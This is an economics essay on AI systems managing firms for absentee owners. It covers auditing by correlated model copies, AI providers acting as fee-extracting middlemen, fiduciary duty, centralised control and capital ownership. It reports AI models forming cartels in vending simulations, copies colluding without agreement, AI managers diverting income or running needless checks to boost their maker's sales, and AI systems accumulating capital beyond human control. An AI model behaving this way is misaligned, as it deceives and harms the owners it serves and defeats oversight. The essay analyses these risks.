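Owners could ask one AI system to check another, and this may be their best defence against a manager they do not understand. It works well only if the systems make different mistakes. If each of three auditors has a 50% chance of missing a fraud, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it half the time, so the second and third audits add nothing.

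Owners would also learn less by comparing their profits with their rivals'. If most firms in an industry use the same model and it wastes a tenth of their income, an owner who makes this comparison will see nothing wrong.

Hanson had already listed agents that can easily act together as a danger. The cartels in Andon Labs' vending machine simulations suggest that models from different companies can agree to act together, though they often broke their agreements. Copies of one model might not need an agreement, since they could reach the same decision separately. Pinter considers a single AI controller that directs capacity in many firms. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which encourages it to divert more, and that diversion exposes those firms to a common disaster, which discourages it. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore make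 diversion better or worse.

Many owners would also be several steps away from the system that does the work. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who hires a wealth manager who relies on an AI system. If the client's money is invested in a company with a board and its own AI manager, four parties stand between the client and the business. If each costs the client 2 per cent of the income that passes through it, the client loses nearly 8 per cent in total.

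### The AI provider as middleman

Whatever an AI manager's goals, the company that supplies it wants to make money. That company could take much of an owner's income through the terms of its contract, without falsifying accounts or breaching any duty. Unlike an Irish middleman, it would charge the owner a fee rather than pay him rent. But if it could raise its fee whenever the firm's profits rose, it would be in much the same position as the middleman.

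Suppose a firm makes 1,000 a year with AI managers, before paying for them, and would make 600 with human ones. The most the AI provider can charge depends on the owner's alternatives.

| The owner's best alternative | Highest fee | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Human managers | 400 | 600 |
| A rival provider that charges 50, if switching costs the equivalent of 150 a year | 200 | 800 |
| Inexperienced people, because the old managers have left | 900 | 100 |

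In the last row, the firm could make only 100 without AI. Its owner would be very vulnerable to a sole provider, but a rival that charged 50 would still protect him. Competition between providers therefore matters more to him than keeping a few experienced people, though those people would be valuable if the providers merged or raised their prices together.

So far the fees look modest. On the simulated vending machine, OpenAI's charges for a year of GPT-6 Astra came to about 5 per cent of the final balance, close to an Irish land agent's commission. Owners can also take some reassurance from history, since Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profit from new technologies has gone to the owners of things the technologies make more useful, not to their developers. Railways, for example, enriched the people who traded the goods they carried more than they enriched railway owners. But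 an AI provider whose model manages thousands of farms might learn how to run one, which railways did not learn by carrying grain.

An AI manager may also decide how much AI the firm uses. If it runs ten checks where two would do, its maker earns more, and the owner may not know that two were enough. Jamaican overseers who hired out their own gangs to the estates they ran had a similar opportunity. This could happen without the manager intending it, since its maker has little reason to correct a habit that increases sales.

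The law forbids human agents to profit in this way. Kolt explains that an agent owes his principal a duty of loyalty. He may not take a personal benefit from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal or use confidential information for himself. He must also tell the principal anything he knows that is relevant to the work. Kolt doubts that current AI agents meet this standard, since companies build them for profit and might use customers' information for marketing or to train new models. The duty to disclose is also hard to apply, because scientists cannot yet reliably determine what a model "knows".

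Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He wants new legal and technical arrangements that make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable. Holding the provider liable looks most promising, because it has money and customers, whereas a model has nothing for a court to seize. An owner could ask the provider to guarantee the model's work, as the Hudson's Bay Company asked its managers for bonds. Providers might charge a lot for this guarantee. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that as automated work becomes cheap, economic rents will go to those who can verify it and take responsibility for it.

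A provider's gains would still go to people if its shareholders can control their own managers. Someone who owned shares in every company might lose 100 as an owner of a café chain and gain most of it back as a part-owner of the provider, but a family whose only asset was one café would lose 100 and get none of it back.

### Who should make the decisions?

An owner could try to protect himself by making the important decisions himself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, study the related choice of whether to give control to local managers or to headquarters. In their model, owning an asset strengthens a person's bargaining position, so he works harder to make the asset valuable. If only the manager of a café knows what the neighbourhood likes, the firm does best when he also owns the ovens.

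AI changes this by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can use. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies already had software that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Once knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to be better with two managers if

λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates everything, and α is the fraction of its value that he could obtain alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make his effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

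The limit also depends on how much headquarters can keep track of. With ten cafés and the same α, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of only five. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, a factor of about 1.25 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers, although rare situations and laws that require human judgement may keep some decisions local.

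Better monitoring could help absentee owners a great deal. Chaucer's Reeve knew more about the crop than the auditors did, whereas a modern owner could have sensors in every field. But the gain goes to whoever can use the information. If only an AI system can follow all of an owner's ten cafés, the owner has replaced ten managers who each knew one café with one manager that knows them all.

Competition may also make it expensive for owners to make decisions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose business to firms that hand more control to AI systems. An owner who insisted on approving every purchase might avoid a 2 per cent loss to diversion but lose 10 per cent of his sales by answering too slowly.

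### The case that owners will gain most

Trammell and Patel expect the opposite danger, that owners of capital will end up with nearly everything. Today an extra machine is worth less if nobody is free to operate it, so adding capital tends to lower the return on capital and raise wages. Once robots can do all the work, extra capital will remain useful without extra workers, and the share of income going to the robots' owners will rise towards 100 per cent.

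They also argue that the example of the English aristocracy doesn't carry over to AI. The entrepreneurs who overtook the landowners were free people who kept their profits, but an AI entrepreneur would be somebody's property, so its fortune would belong to its owner and pass to his heirs. On this view, full automation removes one of the main ways new people have become rich.

Small investors might still miss much of the gain. Trammell and Patel calculate that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and most people cannot buy into such firms while they are growing fastest. This could leave a few families extremely rich and the majority dependent on taxes and charity.

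This is a strong argument about which people would gain if people remain the owners, but it does little to show that they will remain the owners. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the essay's unstated assumptions, including that people will still hold most capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it, and that somebody will still respect their property rights. He thinks that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will end up with all of it. He also sees a problem with forbidding this, because systems that cannot own anything may find it hard to do business.

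Trammell and Patel expect those who save most to end up with an ever larger share of capital. That would then favour AI systems over human owners, because an AI system has no need to spend money on food or holidays. Suppose AI systems somehow acquired 1 per cent of all capital, earned 5 per cent a year on it and reinvested everything. If human owners earned the same return but spent three-fifths of it, AI systems would hold half of all capital after about 160 years without taking anything more.

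Much therefore depends on whether owners can get AI systems that reliably serve them. An owner with such systems does not have to understand his business, because his own AI adviser can watch the AI manager and tell him the truth. Otherwise, every adviser he adds is another agent he cannot check.

### Evidence that would favour each side

A rising share of national income for capital would show that workers were receiving a smaller share, but not which owners were receiving more. A more useful test would compare firms that hand most decisions to AI systems with similar firms that do not. Trammell and Patel would be supported if shareholders of the AI-run firms received more over ten years, after the firms had paid their AI providers. If the AI-run firms reported higher profits but their shareholders received less cash, someone would need to find out where the money had gone.

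The fees that AI providers charged would help show whether the providers had become middlemen. Fees that stayed close to the cost of running the models would suggest that competition was protecting owners. If fees rose fastest for customers who had dismissed their human managers, providers may have been charging those customers more because they depended on the AI.

Researchers could test the auditors directly by giving AI managers control of their own accounts, which no trial so far has really done, and secretly keeping a correct set of books for comparison. Half the managers would be audited by a copy of themselves and half by a model from another company. If the outside models found many more errors, owners would have good reason not to rely on a single provider.

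Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI systems' share of national output separately from that of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. More decisions by AI would only weakly support their fears, since an owner can delegate everything and still receive the profit. A growing stock of assets that no person could sell or redirect would support those fears much more strongly. Laws that allowed AI systems to own property would too, because small amounts diverted from owners could then accumulate.

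It also matters how soon people will need to live on returns. Most people will probably be able to live on wages, whatever managers take from shareholders, until capital becomes self-replicating, meaning that machines can produce more machines with hardly any human work. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether this is happening.
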